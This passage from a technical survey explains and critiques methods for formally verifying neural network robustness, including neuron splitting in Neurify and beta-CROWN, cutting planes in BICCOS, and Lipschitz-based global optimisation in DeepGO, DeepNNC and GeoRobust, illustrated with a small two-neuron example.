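On 40 ACAS Xu queries that had a counterexample, ReluVal found one every time, while the gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded on only 24, even with 50 starting points. ReluVal can also show where the counterexamples lie. In one query, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet. By splitting this range into 262,144 pieces, ReluVal showed that all the wrong advisories occurred beyond 6,402 feet.

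The results for images were more modest. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and classified 98.28% of MNIST digits correctly. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 random test images for L-infinity changes of up to 5, presumably on the grey scale from 0 to 255. Their evaluation describes 1,000 images. ReluVal proved 956 of them robust to changes of up to 1 and 721 to changes of up to 2, and the share then dropped quickly towards zero. The two accounts would be consistent if the 5,000 were 1,000 images tested at five sizes of change, in which case 39.4% would be an average over the sizes and the share at size 5 would be much lower.

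### Splitting the neurons

A verifier can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. One subproblem contains the inputs for which it is at least zero, and the other those for which it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in both, so the verifier no longer has to relax it. On the two-neuron network this gives:

| Subproblem | Linear upper bound on f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 |
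| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | ½(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | ½(3·x1 + x2) + 1 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

The search ends with three subproblems, the same cases that the mixed-integer optimiser works through.

Splitting neurons is complete because the verifier eventually has no unstable ReLUs left to split. Each remaining subproblem then has a single activation pattern, so a linear program can solve it exactly. This works even when the bound equals the true maximum, so the method proves f ≤ 2 as well as f ≤ 2.5. The argument doesn't apply to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which are still curved on both sides wherever the verifier splits them.

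Whether splitting inputs or splitting neurons takes less computation depends on the problem. Halving an input's range can narrow the range of every neuron in the network and stabilise many ReLUs at once, but the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Splitting a neuron directly removes only one relaxation, but the number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable ReLUs rather than the number of inputs. A small perturbation set around an image may involve 784 pixels and only about a hundred unstable ReLUs, which favours splitting neurons. An ACAS Xu property has five inputs, each with a wide range, which favours splitting inputs. According to the tool descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA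 splits both at once.

### Neurify's targeted splitting

Neurify splits the unstable ReLU whose input has the largest estimated effect on the output. It passes each of the two subproblems to a linear solver, along with the linear bounds on the scores and the condition for a violation. If the solver finds no solution, the subproblem is safe. If it finds one, Neurify runs the network on that input to check whether the violation is real or an artefact of the relaxation. If it is an artefact, Neurify splits another ReLU.

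Wang and colleagues tested the effect on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images at each perturbation size. The table shows how many images Neurify failed to settle in time:

| Largest pixel change | Linear relaxation alone | With neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Splitting helps most at a change of 5, where bounds alone often narrowly fail. The improvement at 25 probably comes instead from Neurify finding counterexamples more easily, since they are common at that size.

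To compare the two kinds of split directly, they also gave ReluVal the same linear relaxation as Neurify. Neurify settled up to 65% more cases than ReluVal on three fully connected MNIST networks.

On the 15 ACAS Xu properties, Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal. Neurify's listed times add up to 5.4 hours, compared with 49 for ReluVal. They also claim a 5,000-fold speedup over Reluplex, calling it an average in the introduction and a maximum later. It can't be the maximum, because Neurify was almost 149,000 times faster on one property. The median speedup over Reluplex is about 1,100-fold.

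Neurify could also handle a larger network, DAVE, a self-driving network with 10,276 ReLUs that takes 30,000 inputs and outputs a steering angle. The property required the angle to change by less than 30 degrees. When each pixel could change independently by up to 1, Neurify proved the property for five of ten images and timed out on the other five. With changes of up to 2, it proved the property for one image, refuted it for two and timed out on seven. When all pixels brightened or darkened by the same amount, up to 10, it proved the property for all ten images, because only one number then varies.

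### Making bounds respect the splits

Linear solvers use the split constraints, but they are slow and don't suit GPUs. Backward substitution is fast, but in its basic form it maximises the final formula over the whole input box, including points that the splits have excluded. Suppose we want an upper bound on x1 + f on the square. In the left-hand quarter both ReLUs are off, so x1 + f is just x1. Basic backward substitution maximises x1 over the whole square and gives a bound of 1, although x1 is never positive in that quarter.

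Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with multipliers. If a split requires s ≤ 0 for some linear expression s, then subtracting β·s from an upper bound can't lower it at any point of the subproblem, provided that β ≥ 0. The result is still a valid upper bound there, and its maximum over the whole box may be much smaller. For the left-hand quarter, the constraints are x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. With a multiplier of ½ for each, the bound becomes

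x1 − ½(x1 + x2) − ½(x1 − x2) = 0,

which is exact. In a deep network, the verifier adds such a term whenever backward substitution reaches a split ReLU. It improves the multipliers by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the lower lines. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any step.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of splits contain no inputs, for example x1 ≤ 0 for one ReLU and x1 ≥ 0.5 for another. Basic backward substitution doesn't detect this and may still give a bound that is too high even after every ReLU has been split. With the same multiplier β on both constraints, the extra terms add up to −0.5·β, so the upper bound falls without limit as β grows, which shows that the subproblem is empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. The proof assumes the best possible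 multipliers, but in practice the verifier takes only a few gradient steps on each subproblem.

The results below are for one CIFAR-10 network, with 100 properties and a one-hour limit per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next ReLU to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB computes actual bounds for the few best candidates.

| Verifier | Mean time | Mean number of branches | Timeouts |
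|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The fastest verifier examined 200 times as many branches as the slowest. It processed about 1,760 branches per second, while the linear programs took more than two seconds per branch. The times come from different papers and hardware, but hardware alone can't explain a difference this large. The benefit of the multipliers is easier to see on a deeper network in the same tests, where almost nothing timed out. On that network, Fast and Complete, whose bounds ignore the split constraints, needed 2,455 branches on average, while β-CROWN needed 205 with BaBSR and 41 with FSB.

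Branch and bound also gives a valid result if it stops early, because the worst bound among all the subproblems holds for the whole set. Wang and colleagues used this to compare β-CROWN with methods that don't split. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, CROWN alone verified 1% of the images. A semidefinite relaxation, which is much tighter but takes hours for each image, verified 43.4%, and a multi-neuron relaxation called PRIMA verified 44.5%. β-CROWN verified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be robust. Splitting with relatively weak bounds verified far more images here than the best single relaxation.

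### Reusing what finished branches prove

Basic branch and bound discards a subproblem after proving it safe, but the proof may also be useful in the rest of the search. Let d1 be 1 if the first ReLU in the two-neuron network is on and 0 if it is off, and define d2 likewise for the second. The subproblem with the first ReLU off has a bound of 2, so a counterexample to f ≤ 2.5 must have d1 = 1 and, by symmetry, d2 = 1. If the verifier adds both conditions to the original problem, the bound becomes 2·x1 ≤ 2, which finishes the proof without splitting on both ReLUs in the same branch.

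Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) built BICCOS on this idea in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. If a branch with ReLUs 1 and 3 off is safe, BICCOS adds the constraint d1 + d3 ≥ 1 to every other subproblem. Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, this constraint can exclude neuron values that the network can actually produce, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe. Since the relaxation allows d1 and d3 to be fractions, the constraint can tighten bounds even where the verifier has split neither ReLU.

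A constraint that involves many ReLUs excludes few patterns, so BICCOS tries to remove ReLUs that the proof didn't need. If a branch with ReLUs A and B on is safe, and turning B on would have been enough to prove this, the constraint is that B must be off. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows many shallow search trees, as in the two-neuron example, to collect constraints that involve only a few ReLUs.

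BICCOS extends GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. GCP-CROWN gives each cutting plane its own multiplier, so backward substitution can use constraints that link neurons in any layers. These constraints come from a mixed-integer solver that runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off, while the GPU runs branch and bound. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition. For a large network, however, the mixed-integer solver may not find any useful constraints before time runs out. BICCOS avoids this problem because it gets its constraints from the branch-and-bound search.

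NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), reuses finished branches by recording what they ruled out as logical clauses. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, as a solver for logic formulas would, and uses bounds on the network to check whether a partial assignment can still contain a counterexample. If not, it learns a clause, such as "ReLU 1 is on or ReLU 3 is on". In any later branch with ReLU 1 off, it can then turn ReLU 3 on without computing a bound or trying the other case. NeuralSAT can also restart the search and keep the clauses, which helps if its first splits were poor choices. The example clause means the same as d1 + d3 ≥ 1, but it has no effect until the search has turned one of the two ReLUs off.

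### Removing the part already proved

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear formulas that a verifier has already computed to shrink the remaining subproblem. The bound f ≤ x1 + 2 proves f ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only the strip of the square from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 remains. Bounding f again on that strip gives f ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without any splits.

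The general version, relaxed clipping, works with any linear constraint that a counterexample must satisfy. The constraint may come from the output bound, as here, or from a split ReLU. For each input, the verifier sets all the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then finds the range this input can still take. Together, these ranges form the smallest box that contains all the remaining points.

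The smaller box also tightens the bounds on the hidden neurons. Most verifiers compute these bounds once at the start and keep them, because recomputing them for every subproblem would take too long. With relaxed clipping, the verifier updates them by evaluating its stored formulas on the smaller box. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the formulas takes 10 seconds.

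Some constraints don't shrink the box. On the square, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 still allows each input to take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping keeps such a constraint and uses it to bound each hidden neuron with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For example, if a neuron's input is 2·x1 + x2, it is at most 3 on the square. Subtracting β·(x1 + x2) gives an upper bound of |2 − β| + |1 − β|, which has a minimum of 1 when β is between 1 and 2. The bound's slope changes only where a coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2, so the verifier can find the best β by sorting these values, without a linear solver. If there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

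The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks that use input splitting: neural controllers (lsnc), ACAS Xu and components of computer systems (nn4sys).

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Reduction | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 96.3% | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
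| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 78.6% | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 51.8% | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The times fall much less than the number of subproblems because complete clipping makes each subproblem take longer. On nn4sys it took almost twice as long as no clipping. In total it settled only one more instance, which was on ACAS Xu. It made a bigger difference on harder control problems, which involved proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

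Clipping can also be combined with neuron splitting and with the constraints from BICCOS. Zhou and colleagues counted the instances that each combination verified on four image benchmarks:

| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
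| Upper bound | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS adds more than clipping on oval22, while clipping adds more on the two benchmarks with the largest networks. The best combination comes within two instances of the upper bound on oval22 but leaves 37 undecided on CIFAR-100.

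## How does global optimisation certify a network?

Given a Lipschitz constant K, a verifier based on Lipschitz optimisation only has to run the network, whereas branch-and-bound verifiers compute their bounds from the network's weights and activation functions. The output changes by at most K·r within distance r of an evaluated point. The verifier can therefore evaluate the network at finitely many points, chosen so that every point in the perturbation set is within r of one of them. The largest output on the set is then at most the largest value found plus K·r. Game-based verifiers use the same argument to bound the maximum safe radius from a grid.

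### A sawtooth under the function

Evenly spaced points waste evaluations in places where the output is far from its extreme. A method that Piyavskii and Shubert published in 1972 instead chooses each point from the results so far. Take the minimum of w(x) = |2x − 1| on [0, 1]. The slope of w is never steeper than 2, so K = 3 is valid but not tight. From each evaluated point on the graph, draw two lines that fall away at slope 3, one to the left and one to the right. The function can't drop below these lines, which together form a sawtooth underneath it. Between neighbouring evaluated points a and b, the lowest point of the sawtooth has the height

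(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2

and lies at x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K). The method evaluates w wherever the whole sawtooth is lowest, which replaces one deep tooth with two shallower ones. The smallest value found so far is an upper bound on the minimum.

| Evaluations so far | New point | w at the new point | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
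| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.167 | −0.04 | 0 |

The fourth evaluation doesn't raise the lower bound, because an equally deep tooth remains on the other side of 0.5. After five evaluations, the method has proved w ≥ −0.1 but not w ≥ 0, so with this K it is complete only up to an error. With K = 2, the first tooth would have reached down to exactly 0, and the search would have finished after the third evaluation.

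The search always ends. While the two bounds are more than ε apart, the sawtooth at the next point lies more than ε below every value found so far. A line of slope K falls that far only over a horizontal distance of more than ε/K, so the new point is more than ε/K from all earlier ones. An interval of length L can contain fewer than K·L/ε + 1 such points. In the example, with ε = 0.05, this allows up to 60 evaluations, although five were enough.

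One-dimensional searches are fast enough to run inside other verifiers. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to enclose activation functions between lines. A line of slope m lies above an activation function s if its offset is at least the maximum of s(x) − m·x. The sawtooth gives a sound overestimate of that maximum, using a Lipschitz constant that is easy to find for a single activation function. On an MNIST network with the Mish activation function, the paper's tool, SLiR, certified 63 of 100 images before optimising any slopes, while α-CROWN certified 6 after optimising them. For GELU, which α-CROWN supports with a hand-made relaxation, the corresponding figures were 72 for SLiR and 70 for α-CROWN.

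### DeepGO and the reachability problem

DeepGO, the tool presented in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, applies the sawtooth to whole networks. Its developers, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, start from what they call the reachability problem. Given a network f, a box X of inputs, an error ε and a Lipschitz function o that turns the network's outputs into one number, the problem is to find a value l within ε of the minimum of o(f(x)) on X and a value u within ε of the maximum. Since o(f(x)) is continuous, it takes every value between its minimum and maximum on X.

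Different choices of o give different verification problems. If o is one label's score, l and u describe the output range for that label. For robustness, o can be the largest difference between another label's score and the correct label's score. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so the network is robust if the maximum of o is below zero. The paper's formula also compares the correct label with itself, which gives a difference of 0. The maximum for a robust network is then exactly at the threshold, and a method with an error of ε can't decide that case. Leaving out the correct label's comparison with itself avoids the problem.

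Ruan and colleagues also compare networks by the width u − l, and call the network with the smaller width more robust. The width measures how sensitive a score is, not whether the label can change. A label whose confidence varies between 74% and 100% cannot change, but one whose confidence varies between 49% and 51% may, despite the smaller width.

To handle several inputs, DeepGO nests one-dimensional searches. For two inputs, it uses

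min w(x1, x2) = min over x1 of [min over x2 of w(x1, x2)].

The outer search treats the bracket as a function of x1 alone. To evaluate this function, it fixes x1 and runs an inner search over x2. The same K is valid for the outer search, because the bracket can't change faster than w does. Maximisation works the same way. For the two-neuron network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the inner search gives x1 + 1 as the largest output for a fixed x1, and the outer search shows that this is at most 2.

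The inner searches return approximate values, and their errors add to the error of the outer search, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. To keep the total error within 0.05 over eight inputs, each search must keep its own error to about 0.006. An adaptive version keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and continues whichever looks most promising, instead of finishing every inner search before returning to the outer one.

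The convergence proof has a gap. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the lower bounds converge to the true minimum because they keep rising and never exceed it. That doesn't follow, since a sequence that keeps rising and stays below 2 can converge to 1. They also assume that the evaluated points eventually fill the interval, although the method is designed to concentrate them near the minimum. The result still holds for a valid K, because the spacing argument above proves it for each one-dimensional search.

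### Hard in the number of inputs

If each one-dimensional search takes 10 evaluations, a problem with three inputs takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 runs of the network. Eight inputs take 100 million runs, and an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, takes 10^784. A better search may need fewer than 10 evaluations per input, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Adding neurons makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs, as long as K stays the same.

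Ruan and colleagues give a proof that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change. Their translation from 3-SAT gives every variable an input, which is positive for true and negative for false. A literal x becomes ReLU(x), and its negation becomes ReLU(−x). Each clause's value is the sum of its three literals, and w is the negative of the smallest clause value. They claim that a formula has a solution exactly when w can't reach 0. This is wrong, because the single clause (x1 or x2 or x3) has many solutions, but w is 0 when all three inputs are −1.

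The construction works if the question is instead whether w can be negative. If the inputs range over [−1, 1], the minimum of w is 0 for a formula with no solution and at most −1 for a formula with one or more. An estimate of the minimum with an error of 0.4 would therefore distinguish the two cases, so accepting approximate answers doesn't make the problem easy.

Adding neurons can also increase the number of evaluations by raising K. In the single-input construction from *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, the network needs a slope of roughly 4^n to respond to the nth base-4 digit, so even a one-dimensional search may need exponentially many evaluations.

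Ruan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method's running time depends on the number of inputs, because networks have far more hidden neurons than inputs. But the running time of the exact methods depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, and one MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had far fewer unstable ReLUs than inputs.

### DeepGO's experiments

The first experiment used networks with two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 10, and an error of 0.01. The table compares DeepGO with Reluplex and with SHERLOCK, which combines local search with mixed-integer programs:

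| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report an average speedup of 36 times over SHERLOCK, but almost all of it comes from the last two networks. On the first four, DeepGO was about twice as fast. The comparison is indirect because they took the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own networks on the same data, so the weights may differ. DeepGO's times are more impressive given that it ran on a notebook computer, while the other two tools ran on a 23-core workstation. Its times do not rise steadily with the number of neurons, which is expected because the method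 only runs the network.

The second experiment tested seven convolutional networks, with 5 to 19 layers, on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. For each of 20 images, DeepGO analysed four hand-picked groups of eight pixels with a permitted error of 0.05, letting every pixel in a group take any value from black to white. In one image of a 0, the network's confidence started at 99.95% and ranged from 74.36% to 99.98%. The minimum stays above 50% even after subtracting the permitted error of 5 percentage points, so the label cannot change. For one group of pixels in an image of a 9, two of the seven networks were safe, while the confidence of another could fall to 1.8%. No network was safe for every image and group.

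These perturbations are strong, but each result assumes that the other 188 pixels don't change. Ruan and colleagues don't give running times for the image experiments.

### Everything rests on K

On the two-neuron network, the choice of K determines whether the proof needs few evaluations, needs many, or is wrong. The network outputs 0 at the centre of the square, and every other point is within an L-infinity distance of 1 from the centre. Evaluating the centre therefore gives an upper bound of 0 + K·1 on the output. If this bound is too high, the verifier can divide the square into equal boxes and evaluate the centre of each.

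| K | How to obtain it | Upper bound from the centre | Boxes needed for f ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest slope over all activation patterns | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Interval bounds on the derivatives | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Product of the layer norms | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | Too small | 1, which is false | none: the proof is invalid |

With K = 4 and 16 boxes, every point is within 0.25 of a centre. The highest output at any centre is 1.5, so the bound is 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5. With K = 1, the verifier would wrongly conclude that f never exceeds 1, although f(1, 0) is 2.

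The simplest sound method multiplies together one constant for each layer. Under L-infinity, the constant of a weight matrix is its norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each layer of the two-neuron network has norm 2, so the product is 4. ReLU, max pooling and tanh each contribute a factor of 1, and the sigmoid contributes ¼ because its slope is at most ¼. Ruan and colleagues derive ¼ in their proof but print ½ in the theorem, which is valid but looser. Their softmax formula uses the function's inputs where it should use its outputs, and the correct derivative gives a factor of ½.

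The product is usually too large because of the dependency problem, which also makes plain intervals too wide. The overestimates multiply with depth, so a factor of 2 at every layer becomes a factor of about 1,000 over ten layers.

Bounding the derivatives gives a smaller constant. ReluVal already computes such bounds to choose its splits. Here the derivative with respect to x1 is at most 2 in absolute value, and the derivative with respect to x2 is at most 1, so their sum, 3, is a valid K under L-infinity. The bounds become tighter on smaller boxes, where fewer ReLUs are unstable. On a box inside the left-hand quarter, both ReLUs are off and K is 0. Checking every activation pattern shows that the smallest K for the whole square is 2. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, cite a proof that finding the smallest constant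 is NP-hard in general. Finding a tight K for a large network may therefore be as hard as the original verification problem.

If a network is smooth, a verifier can also use a bound H on its second derivative. It approximates the function near a point by its tangent, with an error of at most ½·H·r² at distance r. At r = 0.1, a slope bound K of 3 leaves an uncertainty of 0.3, while an H of 3 leaves 0.015. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such second-derivative bounds in branch and bound to check whether a controlled system is stable. Each box takes slightly longer to bound, but the search needs far fewer boxes.

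DeepGO can also estimate K instead of computing it, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the smallest valid constant. But the search may stop before then. For |2x − 1|, the first two evaluations both return 1, so the slope between them and the estimate of K are both 0. The lower and upper bounds are then both 1, and the search would stop with a minimum of 1 when the true minimum is 0. A program can easily guard against a slope of exactly zero, but not against every narrow dip between two points.

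The same thing can happen on the two-neuron network. Its outputs at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the steepest slope between any two of these points is 1. With η = 1.1, the bound from the centre would be 1.1, which is still false. A verifier that estimates K from samples can return valid counterexamples, because it finds them by running the network, but it cannot prove that a property holds.

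### From networks to control systems

Many networks control a physical system and receive new inputs that depend on their earlier decisions. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) extends the approach to such systems with a tool called DeepNNC. Given a box of starting states, DeepNNC computes the range of states the system can be in at a later time t. It treats the whole simulation from the starting state to time t as one function, so each evaluation is a simulation run, and uses Lipschitz optimisation to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable. This avoids the error that accumulates when a verifier bounds the state after every step and passes these bounds to the next.

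This requires the simulation to have a Lipschitz constant. Let Ln be the constant of the network, and let Lx and Lu limit how strongly the system's rate of change depends on its state and on the control signal. Zhang and colleagues show that over a control step of length δ, two starting states can move apart by a factor of at most

(Lu·Ln·δ + 1)·e^(Lx·δ).

With Lu = Lx = 1, Ln = 2 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 1.33. The bounds for successive steps multiply, so the resulting constant is sound but soon becomes too large to be useful. It is about 17 after ten steps and nearly 2 trillion after a hundred.

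DeepNNC therefore estimates its constants from the slopes between evaluated points. One version estimates a separate constant for each interval. It takes the steepest slope in the interval and its neighbours, or a share of the steepest slope anywhere if that is larger, and multiplies the result by a safety factor. The share is proportional to the interval's length. Zhang and colleagues state that the results are sound even if the search stops early, but their proof assumes that the constants are valid, which the estimates don't guarantee.

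On six benchmark systems, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds. It was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN*, although one benchmark accounts for 95% of ReachNN*'s listed time. It was also 37 times faster than Sherlock and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0. Its sets of reachable states were smaller than those of the other tools and contained all the states found by simulating from 1,000 starting points. Zhang and colleagues describe the sets as slightly larger than the simulated area, but the sets' listed areas are about twice as large in most cases and 26 times as large in one. This margin makes it less likely that the sets miss a reachable state, but simulation can't rule that out.

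The largest case study was a model aircraft with 12 state variables, six of which varied at the start. DeepNNC found that the aircraft left its safe range within two seconds. The estimated constant matters little here, because a single simulation in which the aircraft leaves that range proves the system unsafe.

### Rotating, scaling and shifting images

Lipschitz optimisation can also handle rotated photographs, which usually lie far outside any small box of pixel changes. The verifier varies the angle instead of the pixels. Rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts together take only four parameters, whereas the image has about 150,000 pixel values. Wang, Xu and colleagues built GeoRobust to find the combination of these parameters with the smallest classification margin. Interpolation between pixels makes the transformed image change continuously with the parameters, so the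 margin has a Lipschitz constant if the network does.

GeoRobust is based on DIRECT, a 1993 search algorithm that doesn't need the Lipschitz constant K. DIRECT evaluates the centre of each box and divides any box that would have the lowest bound for some value of K. Suppose one box has a half-width of ½ and a value of 3 at its centre, and another has a half-width of 1/6 and a value of 1. Their lower bounds are 3 − K/2 and 1 − K/6. The first is lower if K is above 6 and the second if K is below 6, so DIRECT divides both. A third box with a half-width of ½ and a value of 4 can't have the lowest bound for any K, so DIRECT doesn't divide it yet.

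DIRECT eventually divides every box, unless the user limits the depth, so it gets arbitrarily close to the minimum. However, the user can't tell how close it is without knowing K. Wang and colleagues prove that DIRECT may need up to about (K/ε)^n iterations to reach an error of ε with n parameters. If K/ε is 100, that is 100 iterations for one parameter and 100 million for four.

To report an image as verified, GeoRobust needs a lower bound on the margin. It takes the smallest value found so far and subtracts the steepest sampled slope multiplied by the size of the box containing that value. The result is a lower bound only if the true slope is no steeper than the sampled one and the minimum lies in that box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second condition, but the algorithm checks neither, so "verified" is a weaker guarantee here than it is for α,β-CROWN.

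In all five tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share of images GeoRobust verified was the same as the share for which a grid search found no counterexample. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, this share was 74.8%, compared with 70.6% verified by TSS, which averages a network's answers over random transformations. The agreement with the grid search shows that GeoRobust searches well, but both methods could miss counterexamples in the same narrow region.

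GeoRobust's main advantage is that it can handle very large networks. For ResNet50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, it took an average of 2.4 seconds per image with one transformation parameter and 4.5 seconds with four. TSS needed about 1,200 seconds with one. Wang and colleagues also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, with up to 300 million network parameters, on rotations of up to 20 degrees combined with shifts and scaling. The most robust, a large version of the BEiT transformer, classified 85.6% of the original images correctly. It classified 65.6% correctly under the worst transformation found, and GeoRobust counted 58.2% as verified. Another transformer, Swin, classified 34.6% correctly under the worst transformation found, and 13.2% counted as verified.

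In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) apply Lipschitz optimisation to the image transformation instead of the network. They compute sound, piecewise linear limits on each pixel's value under rotation, scaling, shearing or translation, which a network verifier can use as its input set. Because the formula for the transformation is known, a valid Lipschitz constant is much easier to obtain than for a large network. They report settling up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

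### Optimising without a Lipschitz constant

Global optimisation can also get its bounds without K. *E-Globe* (2026) uses α-CROWN or β-CROWN to compute lower bounds on the network's smallest output, and runs branch and bound until the lower and upper bounds are within ε of each other. To find upper bounds, it describes each ReLU exactly, in effect by requiring a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a·(a − z) = 0 for an input z and an output a. Any solution to these constraints is a real run of the network, so its output is at least the true minimum. If safety means that the output is never negative, a negative upper bound gives a counterexample and a positive lower bound proves the network safe.

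SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry by Sarthak Das, searches for counterexamples without using a sound bound on the unexplored inputs. According to the description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, it first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than random sampling. It then improves the most promising points with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidates move through the input space and share their best results, and with a gradient-based local search. It also searches around the best points for nearby counterexamples.

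If SobolBox finds no violation, it uses the smallest and largest outputs it found as the output range, and returns "holds" if that range is compatible with the property. The true range may be wider, because the optimisers may have missed the extremes. Das calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". That description would also fit a "verified" result from GeoRobust, or one from DeepNNC with estimated constants.

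## What does treating verification as a game add?

A Lipschitz constant K can also bound the maximum safe radius, the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) does this with a grid like DLV's. It describes the search of the grid as a two-player game, which its tool, DeepGame, plays with algorithms used in chess and Go programs.

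### The safe radius and feature robustness

DeepGame bounds two quantities. The maximum safe radius applies when an attacker can change any part of the input. Feature robustness applies when the attacker can change only one feature, a group of pixels, and measures how large a change to the most robust feature is needed to change the network's answer. The features must cover the whole image without overlapping. DeepGame can form them by ranking the pixels by their influence on the network's answer, or by using SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive points in an image without a neural network.

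Wu and colleagues give the example of a photograph divided into four features: sky, trees, cat and grass. An attacker who may change any pixels needs to change only two to alter the label. An attacker confined to one feature needs to change three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. The safe radius, counted in changed pixels, is 2 and the feature robustness is 5. An attacker who can change four pixels succeeds on the whole image but fails when confined to the grass. If the attacker can change seven, no choice of feature prevents the attack. Feature robustness is never smaller than the safe radius, because confining attackers can't make their task easier.

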